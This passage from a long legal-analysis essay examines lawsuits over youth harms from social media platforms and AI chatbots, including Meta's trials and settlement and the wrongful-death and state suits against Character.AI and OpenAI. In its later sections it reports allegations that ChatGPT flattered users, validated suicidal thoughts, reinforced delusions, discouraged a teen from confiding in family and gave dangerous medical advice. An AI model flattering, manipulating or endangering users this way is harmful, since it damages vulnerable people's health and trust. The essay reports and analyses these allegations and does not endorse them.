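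Settling can also damage a company's reputation, even if the company admits nothing. Indisputably's *Bregant, Robbennolt, and Winship* describes research in which members of the public tended to see defendants who settled as responsible for the harm, although lawyers often treat settlement as a simple comparison of costs.

Confidentiality matters most for companies that weren't sued. Suppose a developer pays $50 million after its own tests show that a cheap filter would have prevented most of the injuries. If the settlement is secret, its competitors know neither the amount nor the remedy, and they may go on selling chatbots without the filter. Specialised lawyers reduce this problem a little. The plaintiffs' lawyers can sue the next developer with the same experts and a good idea of what the claims are worth, and defence firms can warn their other clients that such claims are expensive.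 But a protective order may stop both from passing on the test results, so competitors could learn that the claims are expensive without finding out that the filter would prevent most of the injuries.

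## The social media lawsuits

Thousands of plaintiffs, including families, school districts and states, have sued Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), TikTok, Snap and Google's YouTube over harm to young users. All four companies have reached confidential settlements with individual teenagers. But in August 2026 Meta also signed a public agreement with most of the states that requires changes to its products. These cases are the nearest precedent for AI, because some of the same law firms are now bringing similar claims against chatbot developers.

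### How design claims got past Section 230

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it removed other posts it disliked, which meant a service that removed nothing would have been safer. Congress responded the next year with Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online platform as the "publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts. If a girl develops an eating disorder after Instagram shows her hundreds of posts that praise starvation, her parents can't sue Instagram for publishing those posts. For 25 years courts dismissed many such suits under Section 230 before discovery, so plaintiffs' lawyers rarely saw a platform's internal documents.

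In 2017 three young people died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour. One of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, and their parents said many users believed the app rewarded high speeds. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the parents could sue despite Section 230, the law that protects platforms from being sued as publishers of their users' posts. Snap could have removed the filter without changing anything its users posted, so the parents were suing it as the designer of a product rather than a publisher. Later that year Matthew Bergman, a Seattle lawyer who had spent decades on asbestos cases, founded the Social Media Victims Law Center to bring more design claims.

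Most of the families' cases ended up before two judges in California, who differed on which claims could proceed. Carolyn Kuhl, who runs the state's coordinated proceeding in Los Angeles, ruled in October 2023 that the platforms weren't products for strict liability purposes. She let the negligence claims continue, though, because features such as an endless feed could harm a child regardless of what the posts contained.

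A month later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who runs the federal multidistrict litigation in Oakland, ruled on the complaint feature by feature. She allowed design claims over weak age checks, poor parental controls, accounts that are hard to delete, and filters that alter a user's face. She found that Section 230 blocked the design claims over endless feeds, recommendation algorithms and the lack of night-time blocks, because fixing those would change what the platforms publish or when they publish it. She still let plaintiffs argue that the companies should have warned users about those features.

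Courts elsewhere disagree even more. One federal appeals court held in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations are its own speech, so Section 230 doesn't protect them. Another ruled for Facebook in 2025 in a case about its algorithm. That year a New York appeals court also dismissed suits by families of people murdered in Buffalo, who said addictive platforms had helped radicalise the gunman. The Supreme Court took up the question of recommendations in 2023 but decided the case without answering it.

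Meta asked the Ninth Circuit to rule on its Section 230 defence before it faced the states at trial. A company that loses an early ruling usually has to wait until the end of the case to appeal. Courts make an exception when a company claims immunity from being sued at all, because going through a trial would defeat the purpose of that immunity. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to apply the exception. Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't give immunity from a lawsuit, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. About 2,400 suits could therefore proceed (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*), although the court hadn't decided whether Section 230 defeats them.

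### Why critics think the courts are wrong

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects mainly to the cost. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, calls the decision misguided and says it makes early dismissal harder for small services as well as big ones. Suppose a small forum has a good Section 230 defence to a $300,000 claim, but the trial judge gets the law wrong. The forum may now have to spend $1 million on discovery and a trial before it can appeal. It would do better to settle, or to delete any discussion that might lead to a lawsuit. Deleting discussion would be a clear case of defensive practice, and it would harm the forum's users.

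A deeper objection is that nobody can separate a platform's design from its content. An endless feed of dull posts wouldn't keep a 13-year-old awake. If the feed does harm only because of its posts, a suit over the feed is really a suit over the posts, the kind Congress meant to prevent. Critics add that choosing and arranging posts is a form of editing, and the Supreme Court indicated in 2024 that the First Amendment can protect it.

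This argument seems strong against claims over recommendation algorithms, where the harm depends heavily on which posts the algorithm picks. It is weaker against claims over other design features. A feed that stopped after fifty posts might let a child sleep without removing any post from the platform. A notification at 2 a.m. wakes her whatever it contains, and Instagram itself supplied the filters that showed girls how they would look after cosmetic surgery. The argument mostly doesn't apply to chatbots, because the developer's model writes the words rather than another user.

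Critics also doubt that social media causes much of the harm. In 2023 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the research didn't support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. This seriously weakens the claim that Instagram caused a national rise in teenage depression, but it matters less to an individual plaintiff, because an app could gravely harm a few users, help a few others and leave the average unchanged.

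### Meta's research and its lawyers

The best-known evidence against Meta came from Frances Haugen, a former employee who leaked thousands of pages of internal documents to journalists and Congress in 2021. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, which makes it a much smaller share of all girls. The leak encouraged people to sue, and discovery in their lawsuits produced far more material.

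A court filing by school districts, made public in November 2025, describes a Meta study called Project Mercury. According to the filing, Meta began the study in 2019 with the survey firm Nielsen to learn what happens when people stop using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. The filing says Meta ended the project and didn't publish the result, and that one employee worried that keeping quiet would look like what the tobacco companies had done.

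Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. That defence has some merit, because people who quit an app know they have quit and may expect to feel better. A result about Facebook users also can't establish how Instagram affects a 13-year-old. Researchers outside Meta could also study the question, and in 2020 economists who had paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks published a similar, fairly small benefit. In court, the study matters because it lets plaintiffs argue that Meta had evidence of harm and told nobody, which can support punitive damages even if the science is uncertain.

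Meta's lawyers may have tried to keep such evidence from existing. The District of Columbia, which sued Meta in 2023, obtained messages indicating that company lawyers had advised researchers to remove or block parts of their work on harm to teenagers to limit Meta's liability. Meta argued that the messages were confidential. Attorney-client privilege normally protects a client's requests for legal advice, but it doesn't cover a client who uses a lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud.

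In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court applied that exception and ruled that privilege didn't protect the messages. Meta said the messages were ordinary legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings. The judge decided only whether the District could use the messages, which requires less proof than showing that Meta deceived the public.

A month earlier, former employees had made a broader accusation. Jason Sattizahn, who had studied Meta's virtual reality products, told the Senate that after Haugen's leak the company's lawyers began to screen and restrict research on risks to children. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022.

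If the accusations are right, lawsuits do discourage some new research. The District of Columbia ruling gives companies a reason not to bury findings, because a company whose lawyers help to bury one may later have to hand over both the finding and the lawyers' advice, and a jury is likely to think the advice worse. But the ruling can't help when a lawyer gives the advice by telephone and leaves no written record, or when researchers learn to avoid questions whose answers could hurt the company.

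### The K.G.M. verdict

The first of the families' cases to reach a jury was that of K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian who said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She blamed the apps for her depression and anxiety. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial began in Los Angeles in early 2026, leaving Meta and YouTube as the defendants.

Meta pointed to her difficult home life, but under California law she only had to persuade the jury that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, not that it was the only one. Because of Section 230, the jury had to disregard the content of the posts and videos she had seen.

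In March 2026 the jury found that the companies had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms and should have warned that the platforms could harm young users, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026). It awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70% responsible.

K.G.M.'s lead trial lawyer, Mark Lanier, had already won huge verdicts over the painkiller Vioxx and Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder. The jurors didn't believe Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Lanier thinks this was because his questions caught Zuckerberg off guard despite thorough preparation (Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*). A lawyer who has cross-examined drug company executives for twenty years can use that skill against companies in any industry,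 whereas an expert on heart attacks can't help in a case about Instagram.

Meta's share of the award was about $4.2 million, which the company earned in roughly 37 minutes at its 2025 profit of about $60 billion. The verdict matters as a guide to what other claims could cost. If half of the 2,400 federal suits each cost Meta the same amount, it would owe about $5 billion, or a month's profit. This estimate is crude because some plaintiffs are school districts and K.G.M.'s lawyers had a strong case to start with. But it shows why a company would take a $6 million verdict seriously, and why one verdict alone wouldn't justify the cost of redesigning Instagram.

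### New Mexico's two awards

A day before the K.G.M. verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued in 2023 under a consumer protection law. His investigators had set up accounts that appeared to belong to children and recorded the sexual messages and material the accounts received, so the state had evidence before discovery began. The state could also accuse Meta of misleading the public about safety in its own statements.

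The jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. New Mexico's law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, so the $375 million penalty equals 75,000 violations at the maximum. Congress and the states wrote many such consumer laws for local shops and salesmen. New Mexico's dates from around 1970, and its maximum penalty would be eight times larger if it had kept up with inflation.

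News reports since August have put New Mexico's award at $942 million, which combines two sums (Newsday, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026). The jury imposed $375 million. After a second phase without the jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta was a public nuisance and added $567 million (Moon, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026). The second sum is meant to repair the damage rather than punish Meta. Biedscheid set aside $420 million of it for treating young people, and the rest pays for prevention, screening and other costs over five years.

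He also ordered changes to the platforms, which K.G.M.'s jury had no power to do. Meta must improve its age checks in New Mexico, partly by using AI to estimate a user's age from their friends and posts. It must also handle reports of child sexual abuse better, limit the hours that people under 17 spend on its platforms, and restrict how its chatbots interact with children. The cap on hours looks more useful than the banners that Meta must display about its safety features, because the cap changes what a child can do, while the banners mostly tell children about tools they could already use.

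Investors hardly reacted. Meta's shares fell by about half a percent the next morning and regained most of that during the day. Investors may have expected a worse result, or they may expect Meta to win its appeal.

### Meta's settlement with the states

Twenty-nine states sued Meta together in federal court in 2023. Four of them, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, were the first to go to trial, in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Reports of what the states were seeking range from around $200 billion (Education Week's *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction*, 2026) to $1.4 trillion (Stanciuc). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified on August 25. Meta settled the next day, before Zuckerberg had to testify.

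Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). Meta denied the allegations. Later reports put the total at $18 billion or more and the number of states at 48. The deal also released Meta from claims over an older privacy scandal, which may explain some of the difference between the totals.

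Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, give the main terms:

- **Time.** Meta must limit teenagers' access and notifications at night, limit their daily use, and prompt them to take breaks.
- **Design.** It must hide the number of likes from teenagers by default, offer them a feed in chronological order, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- **Age.** Within a year it must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart, and its methods have to reach set levels of accuracy.
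- **Checking.** An independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of attorneys general choose together, can see internal documents and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations don't bind the company.

As in the opioid settlements, some of these terms go beyond what a court might have ordered. Gonzalez Rogers had barred the families' design claims over night-time blocks and default time limits, but Meta agreed to both measures.

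About $12 billion of the money is guaranteed. Meta owes the remaining $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by "substantively equivalent obligations" and take on comparable payments. In that case, Meta must also extend the night-time block and tighten the daily limit.

Meta's promise to pay more if its rivals face the same limits makes sense because teenagers can switch apps. If Instagram locked them out at 10 p.m. and TikTok didn't, many would move to TikTok, so Meta would lose advertising money and the teenagers would sleep no better. The condition spares Meta from the strictest limits until its rivals face them too, and it gives the states a $5 billion incentive to pursue those rivals. The tobacco agreement also protected the companies that signed it from competitors that hadn't. However, if the states fail to bind all three of Meta's rivals, the strictest limits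 may never take effect.

Supporters think the deal proves that legal pressure works. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, attributed the deal to the evidence emerging at the trial, a pending California bill and "the prospect of paying real money." Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, another advocacy group, said Meta had conceded that law enforcers can regulate design by asking a court to approve design rules. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance expects that hiding likes and muting notifications will reduce compulsive use.

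Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta who testified for the states, warned parents not to treat the deal as an "all clear". He wants Meta to be judged on whether its safeguards work rather than on whether it has introduced them. In 2025 he and several research and advocacy groups tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers and found that only eight worked fully as advertised, though Meta called their report misleading.

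Other critics say the settlement leaves the core of the product unchanged. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, points out that it doesn't address infinite scroll. Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project also sues AI developers, objects that the settlement relies on parents to police their children when the default algorithm is designed to keep children on the platform. An option to switch to a chronological feed illustrates her point, because a teenager has to find the setting and prefer the duller feed.

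The audits could answer some of these doubts, but parents may never read them. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit for people who work on online safety, says the states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. The attorneys general will learn whether the age checks work, but parents deciding whether to let a 13-year-old join will not, and researchers won't learn whether shorter hours improve sleep. Discovery usually has the same problem, but here six government offices will have the documents and the power to act on them.

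It is harder to judge how much credit the lawsuits deserve. Instagram had already introduced accounts for teenagers in September 2024, with private profiles by default and muted notifications at night. The states had been suing for eleven months by then, but legislators in several countries were also threatening the industry with new laws, and Australia banned under-16s from the main platforms in December 2025. Without the lawsuits, Meta might still have made some of the August changes, but it is much less likely that it would have paid $12 billion or let an outside auditor read its internal messages.

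The guaranteed sum equals about ten weeks of Meta's 2025 profit. The settlement may still deter Meta, because it left the claims of families and school districts in place and Meta can expect to pay again. Its effect on children's safety will not be clear for some time, since the age checks alone have a year to reach the required accuracy.

### Appeals and later cases

The K.G.M. verdict isn't final. A judge rejected requests by Meta and Google to overturn it in June 2026 (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July (630 KHOW's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). Meta has also said it will appeal in New Mexico.

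No second family's case has reached a verdict in Los Angeles. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with a plaintiff known as R.K.C., whose trial was due in August. R.K.C. then dropped the claims against Meta, which paid nothing. The next trial was to combine the cases of S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, who blamed the apps for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. All four companies settled with them, Snap on November 2, two days before opening statements were due.

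Kitson (2026), in *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*, notes that settling keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, had all been likely witnesses. Keeping Zuckerberg off the stand probably helped Meta considerably, given what the K.G.M. jurors had thought of him.

Lanier, who also represented the two teenagers, said they needed "real design changes that protect kids, not case-by-case patches." His clients had just accepted confidential settlements, with no public sign of any such change. Although his duty is to each client and not to other users, he promised to keep trying cases until the companies change their designs. The design changes so far have come from the states.

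A second New Mexico case shows how much the size of an award can depend on how violations are counted. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion for deceiving people about privacy and content moderation on Facebook. The case did not concern teenagers and arose mainly from Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used data from about 87 million Facebook profiles for political advertising. On some counts the jury treated a misleading statement as a separate violation for each of the state's 2.1 million people, whether or not they used Facebook, and reached a total of more than 43 million violations, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

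That works out at about $580 per violation, far below the $5,000 maximum, but the award is 67 times the jury's penalty in the child safety case. A company could learn very little from these figures about how much to spend on protecting children. The state's lawyers had argued that only a sum large enough to affect the share price would change Meta's conduct. The shares were up 2% after the announcement, perhaps because investors doubt that the award will survive. Meta had told the judge that anything above $3.4 billion would be too much.

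Appeals could still undo much of what the plaintiffs have won. If California's appeal courts decide that Section 230 or the First Amendment protects features such as endless feeds, K.G.M. could lose her $6 million, and thousands of similar claims would be worth much less. The agreement with the states would probably survive such a ruling because Meta consented to its terms, but New Mexico's order lacks that protection because a judge imposed it against Meta's wishes.

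## The lawsuits over AI harms so far

Unlike a social media company, a chatbot's developer can't blame other users for a harmful message. Developers have argued instead that a chatbot isn't a product and that the First Amendment protects its output. The first judge to consider both arguments largely rejected the first and left the second open.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which she accused of helping to launch the app. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's output was protected speech, that the app was a service and that it owed Sewell no duty of care (motion quoted in George Mason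 University, 2026).

In May 2025, Conway let most of the case continue. She held that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not for those about "ideas or expressions within the app", according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Garcia could therefore sue over weak age checks, but not simply over the opinions a character expressed.

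The line between a design defect and an idea expressed in the app is hard to apply. When a chatbot agrees with Ruiz, the invented user, that someone is poisoning his food, its reply is an idea expressed in the app. But the model's general tendency to agree with deluded users looks like a design defect, because a developer can measure it over thousands of conversations and reduce it through training. A careful lawyer will sue over the tendency and use the reply as evidence of it.

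Conway was more cautious about Character.AI's free-speech defence. Courts had rejected earlier attempts to hold musicians liable for a listener's suicide because the First Amendment protects songs, and the company wanted similar protection. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, as National Law Review reports. She could have changed her mind after hearing more evidence. If a higher court decides that chatbot output is speech, families could still sue over a missing age check, but suing over a chatbot's flattery would be much harder.

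Conway also kept Google and the founders in the case. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, says she found it sufficient to allege that Google gave the app significant help while knowing its dangers. This matters because Google can pay wrongful-death damages that might bankrupt a start-up.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on confidential terms. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it. A Politico writer cited by George Mason University called the ruling AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". That seems premature, because internal documents transformed the tobacco cases, and Garcia's case ended before a trial could make Character.AI's documents public.

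### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the Raines allege that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, made him dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

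The Raines' strongest design claim may be that OpenAI already had technology to block users seeking copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If they are right, OpenAI can hardly argue that a safer design was impossible. Edelson PC also says its investigators found that, just before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. A jury would easily understand this, but it is weaker evidence of a defect because refusing to talk to a suicidal person may leave them more isolated.

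In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law sued OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, or too quick to flatter users and agree with them.

The two groups then joined the Lanier Law Firm, whose founder won the K.G.M. verdict against Meta and YouTube, in asking for a coordinated proceeding. Their petition, included in the court papers in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lists the features they blame in every case: memory of intimate details, a humanlike manner, flattery, prompts to keep talking and availability at any hour. Many users like these features, and a jury may have to decide whether a memory that helps one person manage a chronic illness is worth the risk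 that it deepens another's delusion.

OpenAI supported the petition to coordinate the cases. Two of Edelson's clients, the Raines and First County Bank (which acts for the estate of a murdered woman), opposed it. Coordination lets OpenAI fight each legal question once, but it also slows down the plaintiffs who are furthest ahead. When Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on February 3, 2026, he paused all twelve cases until a new judge could take over, so the Raines had to wait with people who had sued months after them.

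The new judge, Ethan Schulman, had about two dozen cases by late July. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers told Schulman to expect 50 or more, in litigation that could last for years. In August he appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he warned he would restructure the team if its members didn't cooperate.

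By December the proceeding had 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and whether ChatGPT is a product was still in dispute. Thirty-three cases is far fewer than the 2,400 federal suits over social media, but it is probably enough to keep specialists interested. At the $0.6 million per case expected in the earlier invented example, 33 cases would earn a lawyer about $20 million, against $5 million spent on preparation.

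Economic theory predicts that filings will rise once someone has paid for documents and experts. But these filings began to rise during the pause, when lawyers could not ask a judge to order more discovery. News coverage and the example of the first complaints therefore explain the early growth better than anything the lawyers had found in OpenAI's files.

### Suits over violence

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Both estates blame ChatGPT and are suing in different courts. First County Bank's suit on behalf of Adams's estate is part of the California proceeding. Soelberg's estate, represented by Hagens Berman, filed *Lyons v. OpenAI* in federal court in December 2025.

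Federal judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to dismiss *Lyons* or pause it until the state case ended. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He was deciding which court should hear the dispute, not whether OpenAI was at fault. Still, the decision partly serves the purpose of Edelson's opposition to coordination, because a federal court may rule on ChatGPT's design without waiting for the state court in San Francisco.

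The two cases could also show how jurors treat users and bystanders. Courthouse News quotes the *Lyons* complaint, which describes a delusional world that Soelberg "was more than ready to believe". OpenAI can use that phrase to argue that he was already ill. His estate can answer that a developer with hundreds of millions of users should expect some of them to be ill. In the mother's case, jurors can blame her son or OpenAI, but they have little reason to blame her.

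The largest group of suits over violence concerns the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in February 2026. Edelson filed seven suits in April. According to The Guardian (2026), victims filed 30 more in September, alleging that ChatGPT induced the attack.

The plaintiffs in the April suits allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 for planning gun violence. They say a safety team judged the threat credible and urged the company to tell the police, but that its leaders overruled the team and only closed the account. The attacker then opened another one. OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly in the week before the first suits.

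If these allegations are true, the families have a case that doesn't depend on explaining why a model wrote a particular sentence. It depends on a decision not to call the police, which a jury can understand. The case is also narrower, because OpenAI could address the complaint by changing when it reports users, without changing how ChatGPT responds to them.

In a related case, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her. She says OpenAI's system shut his account over "mass casualty weapons" and a human reviewer restored it. Her first claim is negligent entrustment, which is traditionally used to sue someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk.

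Doe got a court order within days. In April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on May 6 and to hand over copies of his chats, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account. The order may have protected Doe, but it didn't require OpenAI to do anything to protect other people.

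### Governments as plaintiffs

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. These eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming its products were safe. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states say OpenAI kept up a façade of safety with its largely abandoned non-profit status, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and age ratings for its app. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

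A state that sues over false claims largely avoids having to prove that the product caused harm, but the company can stop misleading people without making the product safer. For example, a developer could admit that its chatbot encourages delusions and leave the chatbot unchanged. The remedies a state requests therefore matter as much as the claims it wins.

Oregon's November 17 suit against OpenAI seeks money and stronger safeguards. The state wants at least $2.035 billion for alleged violations of its consumer protection law, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Attorney General Dan Rayfield said no specific incident in Oregon prompted the suit. His department instead cites studies in which ChatGPT exposed children to harmful messages about suicide and eating disorders, according to *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative,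 Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026). Oregon had evidence before discovery began, as New Mexico did in its case against Meta.

These suits will run in at least ten state courts. One court might order OpenAI to verify every user's age while another finds that it did nothing wrong. Ten sets of lawyers can also demand documents, and OpenAI has to win in every court to end the matter. That pressure might lead to a single agreement with design terms, as in the Meta settlement, but Meta fought its state cases for almost three years before settling.

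British Columbia's government also sued OpenAI on September 21, choosing to file in California. It had announced in July that it was hiring law firms in Canada and the United States (Hitchins, 2026, *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel*). It claims that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

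The province also says that OpenAI refused to share the attacker's chat history with it, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. OpenAI may have had good legal reasons not to give a user's chats to a government that requested them. But in a California court, the province can use discovery to demand the chats instead of merely requesting them.

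### If a chatbot is a service

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service in its filings. National Law Review considers this point decisive if a court agrees, because product liability law doesn't cover services. In 2023, a California judge dismissed a design claim against Meta because Facebook was more like a service than a product.

Whether ChatGPT counts as a product probably won't decide the lawsuits against OpenAI. The families suing have also pleaded negligence, and K.G.M. won on negligence even though Judge Kuhl had ruled that the social media platforms in that case weren't products. If the families lost the product argument, their cases could continue, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, which would make its internal documents more important.

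Some plaintiffs prefer to treat the chatbot as a service. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 over a person who used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence and wants the court to treat it like a professional. The parents of a woman with epilepsy make a similar accusation about medicine. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

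A third plaintiff, a Florida pastor, says that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Causation may be easier to prove in medical advice cases than in cases about delusions. A doctor can explain what happens to a patient who stops a drug or arrives at hospital too late, and the chat log should record what ChatGPT advised. Choosing a standard is difficult, because a court that expects ChatGPT to match a careful doctor might lead OpenAI to refuse all medical questions, including those from people who have no doctor.

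### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025. It denied causing Adam's death, said that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. A jury could take those messages as proof that the safeguard worked, or conclude that OpenAI had repeated signs that it wasn't enough.

The argument about an earlier illness fits some plaintiffs better than others. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026, as healthy, with no history of mental illness. It says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. His father alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. If the description is accurate, OpenAI has no obvious alternative cause to offer. That wouldn't prove the conversations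 caused his death, since some teenagers hide their distress from everyone.

OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Its terms forbid using the chatbot for self-harm and require users under 18 to have a parent's consent. But courts usually expect a manufacturer to guard against foreseeable misuse, and a company can easily foresee that teenagers will ignore its terms of service. Oregon's complaint makes this defence harder, because the state alleges that OpenAI often fails to check whether a parent has agreed.

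In cases about violence, OpenAI's main defence is that it had no duty to prevent the crime. A woman sued the company in Florida over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American law generally doesn't require people to stop someone else's crime. One exception comes from a 1976 California case, *Tarasoff*, which requires a therapist to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Nobody knows whether courts will extend that duty to a company whose users discuss their problems with its chatbot.

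One practical argument against a broad duty is that most reports could be false alarms. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to the petition for coordination. Suppose OpenAI's system flags one in a million of them each week for planning violence, and seven of those 700 are real threats. If OpenAI reported all 700, police would visit 693 people who were not planning violence. Some would be novelists, and others would be frightened people who would then stop asking for help.

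The Tumbler Ridge families can reply that OpenAI's staff had already done this sorting and concluded that the user was dangerous. But if OpenAI wins in Florida because it didn't know its user was dangerous, and loses in California because its reviewers did, other developers may conclude that monitoring users exposes them to more liability than not monitoring them. Courts could avoid this by asking what a careful developer *would* have known.

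### What discovery means in these cases

A family that sues over a chatbot often starts with unusually good evidence, because it can read the conversations on the dead person's devices. But it can't see the tests that OpenAI's staff ran before releasing GPT-4o, any warnings they gave, or managers' reasons for going ahead. According to the petition for coordination, the cases will involve terabytes of data and depositions of many employees and experts.

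Victims of violence start with much less evidence, because the conversations belong to the attacker. They need the logs and records of what the monitoring system flagged, who reviewed it and who decided what to do. According to Edelson, about a dozen employees considered the Tumbler Ridge attacker an imminent risk. Each of them could testify under oath, which would make it difficult for OpenAI to present the decision as one person's oversight.

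One victim's chat log can't show how often a model behaves badly, but a ruling in the copyright litigation may help. In January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein ordered OpenAI to give news organisations and other copyright owners a sample of 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, despite the company's privacy objections. If one conversation in 10,000 encouraged a delusion, the sample would contain about 2,000 such conversations. Experts could then compare different versions of the model.

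The families can't simply use the copyright owners' sample, because the owners obtained it for a different purpose and under confidentiality rules. But they can ask Schulman for a sample of their own and point out that another judge thought the copyright owners' request was reasonable.

Discovery also exposes bereaved families to requests for private information. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial and for any videos and eulogies. OpenAI can defend such requests, since friends may know of other reasons for a suicide. But these requests may also discourage families from suing, especially those with less support than the Raines.

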